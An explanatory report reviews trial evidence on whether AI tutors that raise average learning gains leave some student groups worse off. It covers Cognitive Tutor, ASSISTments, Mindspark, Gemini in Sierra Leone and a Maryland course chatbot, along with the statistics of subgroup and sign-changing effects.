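# When AI tutors optimized for average learning gains harm some students: evidence, detection and oversight

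## What is an AI tutor, and when does it harm a student?

An AI tutor is software that chooses or generates instruction, practice or feedback for an individual student. Schools have used such software for decades, mostly in mathematics. Since late 2022, newer tutors have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to converse with students. Developers tune AI tutors, and researchers judge them, mainly by how much students learn on average. But the average can rise while some students learn less than they would have without the software. Researchers still only partly know whether this happens in practice, which students it affects, and how a school or developer would notice.

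### Three kinds of product

The oldest kind is the intelligent tutoring system, which tracks what a student knows and adapts problems and hints to it. *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) describes one example, Carnegie Learning's Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. The course is divided into sections, each covering a set of narrow skills. As a student works on a problem, the software records every right or wrong step and every request for a hint, and updates its estimate of how well the student knows each skill. Once the estimates for a section are high enough, the student moves on. The rule a tutor uses to decide that a student has learned a skill is called a mastery rule. A student who reaches the maximum number of problems without mastering the skills also moves on. In the log data that Sales and Pane analysed, 82% of sections ended with the student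 mastering the skills, and the rest ended with the student moving on without mastering them.

Adaptive practice platforms do less teaching and more selecting of material. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that CK-12, an American non-profit, runs inside its free FlexBook science courses. The platform picks each question to match an estimate of the student's ability. If the student answers wrongly, it shows one piece of help, such as a hint or a few definitions, before a second try. Most questions have several candidate pieces of help, and the platform shows everyone who misses a question the one that worked best on average for earlier students who missed it. A rule like this for deciding what to show a student next is called a policy. ALEKS, another platform, leaves more of the choice to the student. According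 to *Learning Sequences* (2008), it assesses what the student knows and then offers a selection of lessons on concepts that seem within reach.

The distinction between these two kinds is blurry. Schmucker and colleagues, for example, call FlexBook an intelligent tutoring system. The main difference is how much the software controls, either a route through a whole curriculum or the next few minutes of practice.

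A language-model tutor converses with the student and selects whether to reply with a question, a hint, an explanation or the answer. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. In that trial, 76.4% of the tutor's messages were questions meant to lead students towards the next step, and 2.1% were direct solutions. Teachers set the learning objectives and wrote the opening prompts, so the software controlled how the conversation proceeded but not its topic.

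### How researchers measure an effect

The Sierra Leone study was a randomized trial of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Within each school and grade, it randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the others, the control group, had ordinary lessons. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of students should differ in ability or motivation only by chance, so the control group's results can be used to estimate how the other students would have done without the tutor.

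Without random assignment, students who use a tutor may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their scores. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on Goblins, a mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona rolled out to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved at least two problems a week went on to score higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the tutor raised their scores. The same problem arises in a randomized trial if researchers compare users with non-users. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives the example of 100 people assigned to a programme and 100 to a control group, where 20 of the first hundred never take part. Comparing the 80 participants with the other 120 people adds those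 20 to the control group, and people who decline a programme are rarely a random sample.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The effect in Sierra Leone was +0.258 SD, about enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. That is large for an education trial. Matthew Kraft, whose work the Center for Global Development summarizes, found a median effect of 0.10 SD across education trials in high-income countries. He proposed calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those over 0.20 SD large. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, found the same median in low- and middle-income countries.

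Every estimate also has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that the data do not rule out. The interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, or from almost no gain to a very large one. Intervals this wide are common. In a trial of Cognitive Tutor across 73 high schools, Sales and Pane report an effect of −0.10 SD in the first year and +0.22 SD in the second, each plus or minus 0.2. The first-year result is compatible with both a modest benefit and considerable harm.

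The +0.258 SD is the effect of offering the tutor, averaged over every student in the classrooms that had it, including those who barely used it. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for, and Google & Fab AI estimate the effect of completing those hours at +0.380 SD. That is close to 0.258 divided by 0.69, a calculation that assumes students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. If they gained something, 0.380 is too high. NCEE's *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* (2009), a methods report for the US Department of Education, warns that the effect of an offer may understate the effect on students who took it up. The effect of an offer can understate harm in the same way. If a quarter of students use a tutor and lose 0.20 SD each while the rest ignore it, the effect of the offer is −0.05 SD, which is too small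 to detect with intervals as wide as those above.

### Averages and subgroups

The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between students offered a tutor and comparable students not offered one. A subgroup effect is the same difference among students who share a characteristic, such as low prior scores. An invented example shows how the two can differ.

| Group | Share of students | Effect of the tutor | Contribution to the average |
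|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | +0.20 SD | +0.16 SD |
| Minority | 20% | −0.10 SD | −0.02 SD |
| All students | 100% | | **+0.14 SD** |

An evaluator who saw only the last row would report a success, with a larger effect than the median education trial. But in a school of 1,000 students, 200 would be in the group that lost ground. The average can also hide large losses. If the majority gained 0.20 SD, the average would stay positive until the minority's loss reached 0.80 SD.

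Subgroup estimates are less precise because each subgroup contains fewer students. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a set of British trials of an AI tutor for science, gives separate effects by Pupil Premium status, an English marker of disadvantage. The effect was 0.28 SD for disadvantaged pupils, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.59, and 0.35 SD for other pupils, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two estimates are close, and both groups probably gained, but for disadvantaged pupils, the group people worry about most, the data do not quite rule out a small loss.

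The tutor's effect on a single student cannot be determined without extra assumptions. Sales and Pane define that effect as the student's score with the tutor minus the same student's score without it. Each student takes the test under only one of those conditions, so one of the two scores is always missing. Randomization solves this problem for groups, because the average score of students without the tutor can be used to estimate what the students with it would have averaged otherwise. This gives only an average effect, so a subgroup effect of +0.20 SD could mean that everyone gained a little or that many gained and some lost. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, make the same point about medicine, where the average effect among patients with a given profile is not the effect on any one of them. Estimating the fraction harmed,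 meaning the share of individual students who would have done better without the tutor, requires separate methods.

### Worse off, worse served or further behind

People who say that a tutor harms some students may have quite different complaints in mind.

A tutor does absolute harm when a student learns less with it than with the teaching it replaced or supplemented. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to teach with or without a language-model tutor on the course site. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

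A comparative shortfall occurs when a student learns less than they would have with another available tutor design. The trial in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two versions of a tutor in a Python course, one that adapted the order of practice problems and one that kept it fixed. Beginners learned more with the adaptive order, so those given the fixed order had a comparative shortfall. For students who already knew some Python, the advantage of the adaptive order was 0.249 SD smaller and not distinguishable from zero. The trial cannot show whether beginners given the fixed order did worse than they would have in an ordinary class, because every student had a tutor. Contractor and Reyes (2026) describe this as a general problem in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, since comparing a tutor with another active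 way of learning measures its relative value but not its absolute effect.

Gap widening means that students who started ahead gain more than those who started behind, even if everyone gains. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD of initial mathematics proficiency. By that estimate, an average student gained about 0.25 SD and a student one SD below average gained about 0.05 SD.

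Each of the three can occur without the others. In the invented cases below, half of the students start ahead and half start behind. Every figure is an effect compared with having no tutor, and the average effect of the tutor in use is positive in every case.

| Ahead: tutor in use | Ahead: other design | Behind: tutor in use | Behind: other design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 SD | +0.30 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | Gap widening only |
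| +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.25 SD | Comparative shortfall only |
| −0.10 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.20 SD | +0.20 SD | Absolute harm only |

In the last case, the stronger students lose and the gap narrows, so a school that tracked only the gap would count this as progress. The 80/20 example includes absolute harm, but whether the gap widened depends on who the 20% are, and we can't assess comparative shortfall without a second design to compare.

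Absolute harm is a reason to change the tutor or withdraw it from the students it harms. If students have a comparative shortfall instead, withdrawing the tutor could leave them even worse off.

### Effects that change sign

Statisticians distinguish two ways a treatment's effect can vary between subgroups. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, call the variation quantitative when the effects differ in size but share a sign, and qualitative when the treatment benefits one subgroup and harms another. Plainer names are size-only and sign-changing variation.

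When a tutor's average effect is positive, some group is worse off than without the tool only if the effect changes sign between groups. If every group's effect had the same sign, a positive average would mean that every group gained, however unequally. So a finding that effects "vary" by prior attainment does not by itself show harm. Sign changes are also more robust than differences in size, which can depend on the scale. Suppose a tutor raises one group from 40 points to 44 and another from 80 to 88. The second group gained twice as many points but the same percentage. A fall from 40 to 36 is a loss on either measure. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) makes this argument and adds that sign changes matter more when the aim is to avoid harm, though differences in size are usually easier to detect.

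Signs of such effects are fairly common in education, but proof is harder to find. Zhao and colleagues cite studies of 55 schools that replaced the long summer break with shorter, more frequent ones. Achievement rose on average, but at least one individual result was significantly negative before correcting for the number of results examined. With that many results, one may be significantly negative by chance.

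The Sierra Leone trial contains a more direct example. The tutor's effect was −0.078 SD in grade 7 and about +0.35 SD in grade 8. Taken at face value, the younger students lost a little from a tutor that produced a large average gain. The researchers had planned to look at each grade before the trial began, which makes the result more credible. But the grade 7 figure comes from only 16 of the 48 classrooms, and its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, is about a third of the one for the whole trial. Fewer classrooms should normally mean more uncertainty, and standard formulas are known to understate uncertainty when there are few classrooms. The result is worth following up, but it does not establish harm.

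### Which students to look at

A tutor's effect may depend on a student's prior attainment, because the tutor adapts to what the student already knows. It may also depend on age and grade, because younger students may read and type less fluently and need more help to stay on task. Language matters especially for language-model tutors because they teach through text, and a student still learning the language of instruction has to understand the text before working on the mathematics. Some disabilities create the same barrier. Jing Liu, who studied the tutor Goblins, told Barshay that its use of spoken conversation probably helped explain why it reached English learners and students with disabilities. Goblins could also speak Spanish and six other languages. But in Sierra Leone, where most students read English poorly, the effect of the tutor did not vary detectably with reading scores.

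Family background can determine how much other help a student has when the software fails. At Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students. Gender is worth checking even when there is no obvious reason to expect a difference. In Sierra Leone, girls scored lower than boys overall, but the tutor's effect on them was not reliably different. School setting affects access to devices, internet connections and teacher support. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 American studies in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* and found smaller effects in those that included rural schools.

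The same analysis shows that the available data often support few conclusions about particular groups of students. Leite and colleagues estimated the effect in studies of students in poverty at 0.303 SD, with an interval from −0.372 to 0.977, which gives almost no information about whether those students gained. They had to leave out gender and ethnicity because more than half of the values were missing.

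A tutor can also harm a student in ways that test scores don't measure. It can take time from other work, and where students choose how long to study, a higher score may reflect extra hours rather than better teaching. It can also weaken their engagement or confidence. At Maryland, participation in online course activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD, far more than grades did. Enjoyment is a poor guide to these harms, since a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found that students often report better experiences with AI tools that do not improve their learning. Of the 52 causal studies of generative AI in education that they had collected, 11 measured a social or emotional outcome.

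## Who gained and who lost from tutoring software before chatbots?

Many of the largest trials of AI tutors predate language models. They tested intelligent tutoring systems and online homework platforms, often over a full school year and across dozens of schools. Some reported separate results for particular groups of students, though many did not.

### Pooled results for low achievers

*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, a meta-analysis by Leite and colleagues, combines 77 effect estimates from 18 randomized trials of 11 tutoring systems. The average effect was 0.271 SD. It was 0.270 SD (interval 0.063 to 0.477) in trials that recruited low achievers and 0.216 SD in trials open to students in general. Leite and colleagues conclude that elementary and middle schools can adopt these tutors widely, whatever their students' previous achievement.

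The first of those subgroup figures is good evidence that low achievers gained, on average, in trials that recruited them, but much weaker evidence about low achievers in ordinary classrooms. Each of the 77 estimates is an average over all the students in a study, and the analysis compares studies rather than students within the same class. A trial in which a minority of students did worse can therefore look the same in the meta-analysis as one in which everyone gained.

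Studies of low achievers may also differ from other studies in ways unrelated to the students, such as which tests they use and when they give them. Leite and colleagues found an average effect of 0.460 SD on tests taken immediately after the tutoring and 0.155 SD on tests at the end of the school year. The average effect was 0.483 SD on tests written by the researchers and 0.200 SD on standardized tests. If trials with low achievers used tests that tend to show larger effects, the pooled figures could look similar even though low achievers gained less.

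One reading tutor, the Intelligent Tutoring System for the Structure Strategy, accounts for 39 of the 77 estimates. Its effect was 0.500 SD in general samples and 0.278 SD among low achievers. This compares different samples, but it holds the software constant, and it suggests that low achievers gained little more than half as much as students in general. If so, the tutor would have widened the gap even though both groups gained.

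Trials that included rural schools had an average effect of 0.146 SD, against 0.298 SD for trials that included urban ones. Leite and colleagues suggest that older computers and slower internet connections may explain the difference. But many trials included several kinds of school, so 0.146 SD is the average effect on all students in trials that included rural schools, not the effect on rural students alone. The interval for that average, from 0.053 to 0.239, is entirely above zero.

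Only eight of the 18 trials reported dropout separately for the tutor and control groups, and in three of those eight the difference was large. If students who struggle with a tutor are more likely to miss the final test, a trial will overstate the tutor's benefit and may not detect the harm at all.

### An older finding of harm

An earlier meta-analysis, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), found a much worse result for low achievers. It pooled 26 reports on school mathematics from 1997 to 2010. Across all students, the tutors did about as well as ordinary classroom teaching, with average effects between 0.01 and 0.09 SD depending on the method. For low achievers, the estimate was −0.18 SD after adjustment for factors such as starting scores, with an interval from −0.32 to −0.05. Taken at face value, this estimate means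 the tutors harmed low achievers in absolute terms, which the near-zero average does not show.

However, the estimate comes from only three studies:

- Biesinger and Crippen (2008) studied remedial mathematics software with 3,566 students, without random assignment. The adjusted effect was +0.13 SD.
- Smith (2001) randomly assigned 445 students to Cognitive Tutor Algebra or ordinary teaching. The effect was −0.07 SD.
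- Plano, Ramey and Achilles (2007) studied Cognitive Tutor Algebra with 779 students, without random assignment. The adjusted effect was −0.48 SD.

The negative average depends heavily on the study by Plano, Ramey and Achilles. Before adjustment, students with the tutor in that study scored 1.57 SD below the comparison group, and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper attribute much of this gap to differences that existed before the course began. Adjusting for pretest scores reduced the gap to 0.48 SD, but the groups started so far apart that some of the original difference may well remain. The one randomized study found almost no effect.

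The result also depends on the statistical model. The interval from −0.32 to −0.05 assumes that all three studies measured the same true effect, which is hard to believe of different software in different schools. When Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper allowed the true effect to vary between studies, the estimate was −0.16 SD with an interval from −0.49 to 0.18, which is compatible with either a large loss or a modest gain. They advise caution, noting that only three studies provided results for low achievers.

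Leite and colleagues correctly say that their analysis did not replicate the older finding, but the two analyses cover quite different evidence. All three older studies of low achievers covered high-school mathematics. Only two of the 18 newer trials focused on high-school students, and about half of the newer estimates come from the one reading tutor. The newer analysis is reassuring about younger students, especially in reading, but it does little to settle whether low achievers in high-school algebra lose from tutoring software.

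### Cognitive Tutor Algebra I

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran the largest trial in high-school algebra between 2007 and 2010. They matched schools in pairs and randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt the Cognitive Tutor Algebra I course. Sales, Prihar and colleagues report in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* that nearly 20,000 students took part, in 70 high schools and 76 middle schools across seven states. The recommended schedule was two days a week with the software and three with a teacher and textbook, while the comparison schools kept their existing algebra courses. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole course rather than the software alone.

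The high-school effects mentioned earlier, −0.10 SD and +0.22 SD, came from different cohorts of students. In middle schools, the effect was close to zero in the first year and about +0.2 SD in the second. In the analysis by Pane and colleagues, only the second-year high-school result was statistically significant, and it was borderline. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a review for the US Department of Education, marks neither high-school result as significant.

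Averaging results across years can hide a loss to one cohort. The simple average of the two high-school results is +0.06 SD, which would look like a small success. But if the first-year estimate is right, the first cohort learned less algebra than it would have with the old course, and the second cohort's gains did not help those students. The first-year interval is too wide to establish that loss.

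It isn't clear why the effect was larger in the second year. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) found in the log data that students moved on without mastering a section more often that year. This suggests that, for at least this feature of the design, the improvement didn't come from teachers learning to use the course as its designers intended. It doesn't mean that skipping mastery helped, since much else could have changed between the two years.

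The trial's headline results are broken down by year and school level, not by type of student. What Works Clearinghouse lists one result per high-school cohort, with no breakdown by prior attainment, language or family income. About 9% of students in the participating high schools were English learners, so even a large loss among them could have little effect on the average. If English learners had lost 0.50 SD in the second year, the other 91% would have needed to gain only 0.29 SD to produce the reported average of +0.22 SD.

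The evidence of harm is clearer for a related product, Cognitive Tutor Geometry, which Pane and colleagues also tested in a randomized trial, with 699 high-school students. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper put the effect at −0.19 SD, with an interval from −0.34 to −0.04, and What Works Clearinghouse rates the course as having potentially negative effects. This harm was visible in the average effect, without a subgroup analysis.

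### ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

ASSISTments is a free online homework platform that gives students hints and immediate feedback and shows teachers how their students did. Researchers tested it from 2012 to 2014 in Maine, where a state programme gave every student a laptop. They randomly assigned 23 of 45 middle schools to use it for seventh-grade mathematics homework, with training for the teachers. Sales and colleagues report an effect of 0.18 SD, plus or minus 0.12, on a standardized test at the end of the second year.

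The main results, published in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016), showed that students with low prior achievement benefited most from ASSISTments. On that evidence, the software helped both stronger and weaker students and narrowed the gap between them.

A later replication in North Carolina found a smaller average effect of 0.10 SD at the end of eighth grade, a year after students had used the platform. The Overdeck Family Foundation, an American education funder, reports that 21.5% of students in the ASSISTments group reached proficiency, compared with 15.8% in the control group. The benefit was larger for students of colour than for White students, and for Hispanic students than for others. Students with high prior achievement also appeared to gain more than those with low prior achievement, the reverse of the pattern in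 Maine, but the evidence for this was marginal.

The schools differed and the later trial measured results after a longer delay, which could explain the reversal. One or both of the prior-achievement findings could also be due to chance. A district that had read only the Maine results would have expected its weakest students to gain the most, but the North Carolina results don't support that expectation. The subgroup findings reported from the two trials don't show a loss for any group.

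### Mindspark in Delhi

Mindspark is an Indian tutoring system that sets work at each student's actual level, which may be several grades below their enrolled grade. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied after-school centres in Delhi that combined the software with small-group teaching. A lottery among 619 students decided who could attend for free. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who lost.

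Students with low and high starting scores made similar gains, so the programme neither widened nor narrowed the absolute gap between them. In relative terms the weaker students gained far more, because similar students without Mindspark were making almost no progress at school. There was no sign that any group lost. However, the centres added teaching time instead of replacing lessons, so students gave up less to use the tutor than those in the Cognitive Tutor trial did. A programme can avoid absolute harm more easily when it adds to school than when it replaces part of it.

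### Gains on some problems and losses on others

A test score is itself an average over the problems in the test. Sales and colleagues went back to the Cognitive Tutor and Maine trials and estimated a separate effect for each multiple-choice problem. This gave 160 estimates across both years and both school levels, and about eight would look significant by chance even if the software had no effect. To guard against such false positives, they estimated each trial's effects together in a statistical model that pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

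Cognitive Tutor's average effect in middle schools was close to zero in both years, but the effect varied a lot from one problem to another. For a student with a 50% chance of solving a problem, the effects on two problems typically differed by around 7.5 percentage points. In the first year, the course lowered performance by roughly 10 points on each of eight problems, and by about 17 points on a ninth, which asked students to match a linear equation to its graph. It raised performance by similar amounts on three other problems.

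In high schools, the first-year losses were concentrated in three problems that required students to manipulate algebraic expressions and one that asked for the length of a triangle's side. By the second year these losses had disappeared, and there were clear gains on problems about the graphs of functions. The ranking of problems was fairly stable between the two years, with a correlation of 0.69, so the variation across problems is unlikely to be just noise.

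The average effect therefore depends on the test. If the exam had contained more problems on manipulating expressions, the first-year result would have been worse with the same students and software. A student can also gain overall and still lose something needed for the next course. But these figures are averages over students, so we can't use them to tell which students lost ground on a topic.

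Sales and colleagues could not explain the pattern in Maine. They found no evidence for one plausible explanation, that the largest gains came on problems that resembled students' ASSISTments homework.

### Four algebra programmes in one district

A trial of four algebra programmes in a school district in the south-eastern United States offers evidence that effects may be positive for some groups of students and negative for others. From Here to There is a game in which students drag symbols around the screen to turn one expression into another. DragonBox is a puzzle game that teaches the rules of algebra before it introduces the notation. The third programme used ordinary ASSISTments problem sets, with hints and immediate feedback. The control group had the same problem sets, but received hints and feedback only after finishing each set. Researchers randomly assigned students within classrooms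 and planned nine weekly half-hour sessions.

All three programmes did better on average than the control version, although the result for immediate feedback was not statistically significant. The table gives the average effects in SD and how they varied with students' prior algebra scores and first language.

| Programme | Average effect | Change for each SD of prior algebra score | Difference if English is not the first language |
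|---|---|---|---|
| From Here to There | +0.123 | +0.146 | −0.309 |
| DragonBox | +0.185 | +0.049 | −0.345 |
| Immediate feedback | +0.100 | +0.007 | −0.339 |

The benefit of From Here to There depended on what students already knew. The effect was about +0.12 SD for students with average prior scores and fell to zero for those about 0.84 SD below average. If prior scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes with them in a straight line, about a fifth of students were below that point and would have learned more from the control version. Students had to work out the rules of algebra from the game without direct instruction, which may be harder for those who know little algebra. Prior scores made no detectable difference to the effects of the other two programmes.

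For students whose first language was not English, subtracting about 0.3 SD from each average leaves roughly −0.1 to −0.2 SD under all three programmes. This is surprising for the two games, which contain very little English. The control version had written instructions and word problems, so these students might have been expected to find it the hardest of the four.

This does not prove harm. The difference between the two language groups was statistically significant for both games and narrowly missed significance for immediate feedback, but that tests whether the groups differed, not whether the second group did worse than it would have with the control version. The standard errors of the differences run from 0.13 to 0.18 SD, so an apparent loss of 0.1 or 0.2 SD could easily be no loss at all. Also, 1,760 of the 3,612 students never took the final test, largely because of absences during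 a wave of Covid-19. The control group used software too, so a real loss would mean that students learned less than they would have with the control version, not that the software harmed them in absolute terms.

Smaller experiments inside ASSISTments show how easily an effect can appear to reverse between groups of students. *Observing Personalizations in Learning* (Yin, Patikorn and colleagues, 2017) compared video hints with text hints by how many students completed the assignment. In one experiment with 110 students, the better type of hint was different for the half with higher previous accuracy than for the half with lower. The researchers then pooled nine such experiments, used half of the data to find groups that seemed to respond differently, and checked those groups in the other half.

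In that second half, students did better with text hints in seven of the 11 groups and with video hints in four. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, both in favour of text. In one of those two groups, 19 of the 24 students given text hints finished, compared with 17 of the 38 given video. Yin and colleagues concluded that the size of the effect varied between groups, but found no evidence that it reversed. With so few students in each group, they could have missed a real reversal.

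### How often trials have shown harm to a subgroup

None of these trials establishes that a tutor with a positive average effect harmed an identifiable group of students in absolute terms. The strongest evidence of absolute harm is for Cognitive Tutor Geometry, but its students did worse on average. The older estimate for low achievers would be an example of a harmed group if it were reliable, but it relies on one non-randomized study. The estimates for students whose first language was not English are probably the best reason to look further, though they compare one kind of software with another.

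Differences in the size of the benefit are more common, and they don't consistently favour low or high achievers. Low achievers seem to have gained less than other students from the reading tutor and From Here to There, more from ASSISTments in Maine, and about the same from Mindspark. These results don't support a general claim that tutoring software widens or closes gaps.

Most trials have no published results for most groups of students. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper collected 31 comparisons with classroom teaching, of which three gave results for low achievers, and the trials that Leite and colleagues pooled often left out gender and ethnicity. When trials do report results for subgroups, the groups are often too small to reveal a moderate loss. The lack of proven harm is therefore weak evidence that these tutors were safe for everyone.

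## Who gains and who loses from tutors built on language models?

Most trials of language-model tutors have been smaller and shorter than the major trials of older tutoring software. The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode is one of the larger ones. Google & Fab AI published its results by mathematics score, reading score, gender, age and grade, which makes the trial useful for checking whether any students did worse while the average rose.

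### Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone

The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes. Teachers introduced each lesson and led a class discussion at the end. The tutor replaced part of ordinary mathematics teaching, so any group that learned less with it was worse off in absolute terms.

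The average effect was +0.258 SD. The table shows how the estimated effect changed with each characteristic that Google & Fab AI examined.

| Characteristic | Change in the tutor's effect (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit of starting mathematics score | +0.195 | 0.060 |
| Each extra unit of starting reading score | −0.027 | 0.061 |
| Girls compared with boys | +0.083 | 0.093 |
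| Older than expected for the grade | +0.041 | 0.073 |
| Grade 8 compared with grade 7 | +0.429 | 0.142 |

Only starting mathematics score and grade made a detectable difference. The interval for the effect of starting score runs from 0.074 to 0.315, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the widening gap.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the starting score at which the benefit would reach zero. The estimated effect was 0.250 SD at the average starting score and fell by 0.195 SD for each unit below that, so it would reach zero 1.28 units below the average (0.250 / 0.195). Students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85 units, which puts that point about 1.5 standard deviations below the average student. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of students started below it.

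The estimate that 7% of students would lose is a straight-line extrapolation from two published coefficients, not a measured harm. Among the weakest students, the benefit could just as well level off near zero as turn negative. The 7% is also very uncertain. If the average effect stays at 0.250 SD and only the slope varies within its 95% interval, the share ranges from almost nobody to about 18%. The implied losses are small, at about 0.08 SD for a student two standard deviations below average. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the gap widens, but very weak evidence of harm to the weakest students.

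The apparent widening of the gap between stronger and weaker students may partly reflect their grade rather than their starting scores. Students in both grades took the same tests, so those in grade 8 probably started with higher scores, and the tutor also did much better in grade 8. Google & Fab AI examined starting score and grade in separate statistical models. A model with both would help to separate their effects. Starting scores are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the grades, however. At 0.195 SD per unit of starting score, grade 8 students would have had to start 2.2 units ahead, which is more than two and a half standard deviations.

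It is unclear why weaker students might gain less. Google & Fab AI suspect that the main barriers are motivation, digital literacy and reading. The trial doesn't support reading as a barrier, since students at the lowest reading level gained about as much from the full 12 hours as other students did. But perhaps nearly everyone read too poorly for the comparison to reveal much. Students shared devices, so the researchers could not match conversations with Gemini to individual test results and check whether weaker students received worse help or left the work to their partners.

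The researchers also planned to estimate separate effects for five areas of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, but dropped this analysis because the test had too few questions in each area. The trial therefore can't show whether students gained in one area and lost in another, as students using Cognitive Tutor did.

### A possible loss in grade 7

The grade 7 effect of −0.078 SD has a standard error of 0.037, so taken at face value it is a statistically significant loss, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to −0.01 SD.

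Grade 7 had only nine classrooms with the tutor and seven without. With so few classrooms, one unusually good control classroom, or one teacher who struggled with the new lessons, could account for a difference as small as 0.078 SD.

The standard error for grade 7 is also suspiciously small for so few classrooms. The standard error for the whole trial is 0.115, so a third as many classrooms would ordinarily give one of about 0.20. The interval for grade 7 would then run from roughly −0.47 to +0.31 SD, which includes both severe harm and a large benefit.

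Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The difference between the two grades is three times its standard error, so it would still be statistically significant after a correction for five tests, if that standard error is right. The loss in grade 7 is only about twice its standard error and would not be. The evidence that the tutor worked less well in grade 7 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm there.

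Google & Fab AI also departed slightly from their plan to analyse each grade separately. They instead fitted one model to both grades so that they could test the difference directly. This was sensible, but it means the published grade 7 figure is not quite the one they had committed to in advance.

The result may not apply to typical grade 7 students because only students aged 13 or over could use Gemini in the trial. Where a school had no room to move younger students elsewhere, the researchers left out classrooms with many of them. The evidence therefore excludes the youngest students, who might find a text-based tutor hardest to use.

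The main text of the report discusses the larger gains of stronger students, but the grade 7 result appears only in an appendix. Google's public announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), also acknowledges that stronger students benefited most. It says that the majority of students benefited and does not mention grade 7. The claim about the majority may well be true, but the trial can't establish it, because a positive average could also come from large gains for fewer than half of the students.

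A fragile result like this one is worth reporting alongside the average, mostly because it is easy to check, since Google and its partners are already running similar trials in other countries. If younger students do worse again, chance will be a much less plausible explanation.

### An average loss at the University of Maryland

In Maryland, even the average effect was negative. Liu and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the university's chatbot to their course sites. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answers questions using materials the instructor selects.

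Students with access to the chatbot viewed fewer course pages and were active on fewer days, in addition to the falls of 0.37 SD in grades and 0.90 SD in participation described earlier. Their homework scores were no better and may have been worse.

If the estimate of a larger loss among first-generation students, who are the first in their families to attend college, is also correct, the chatbot harmed students on average and harmed first-generation students more. A university that monitored only the average would have noticed the harm but underestimated it for first-generation students.

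The grade result is less secure than it looks from the headline estimate. The October working paper, Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gives only the same-course estimate, −0.37 SD, in its abstract. The abstract of a later version adds the estimate for all courses, −0.29 SD, which is significant only at the 10% level. The same-course comparison is fairer because it doesn't compare grades across subjects, but it includes only some of the 30 instructors.

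A bigger difficulty is that few students used the chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen argues that such large effects are not believable with so little use, and that this alone would be a reasonable basis for dismissing the findings.

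A simple calculation supports part of this criticism. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, it would have had to lower the grades of that 15% by about 1.9 SD each to lower the average grade across all courses by 0.29 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives an implausibly large fall of about 6 SD per user, so using the chatbot can't be the main cause of these differences.

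That leaves two kinds of explanation. One is that offering the chatbot changed the course for everyone. Students may have taken its presence as permission to rely on ChatGPT or other AI tools, or instructors may have changed how they taught once they had it. Liu and colleagues stress that students were surrounded by other AI tools. If so, the harm is real but comes from introducing the chatbot, not from conversations with it. The effect of offering the chatbot includes this indirect harm, which would matter to a university deciding on a rollout.

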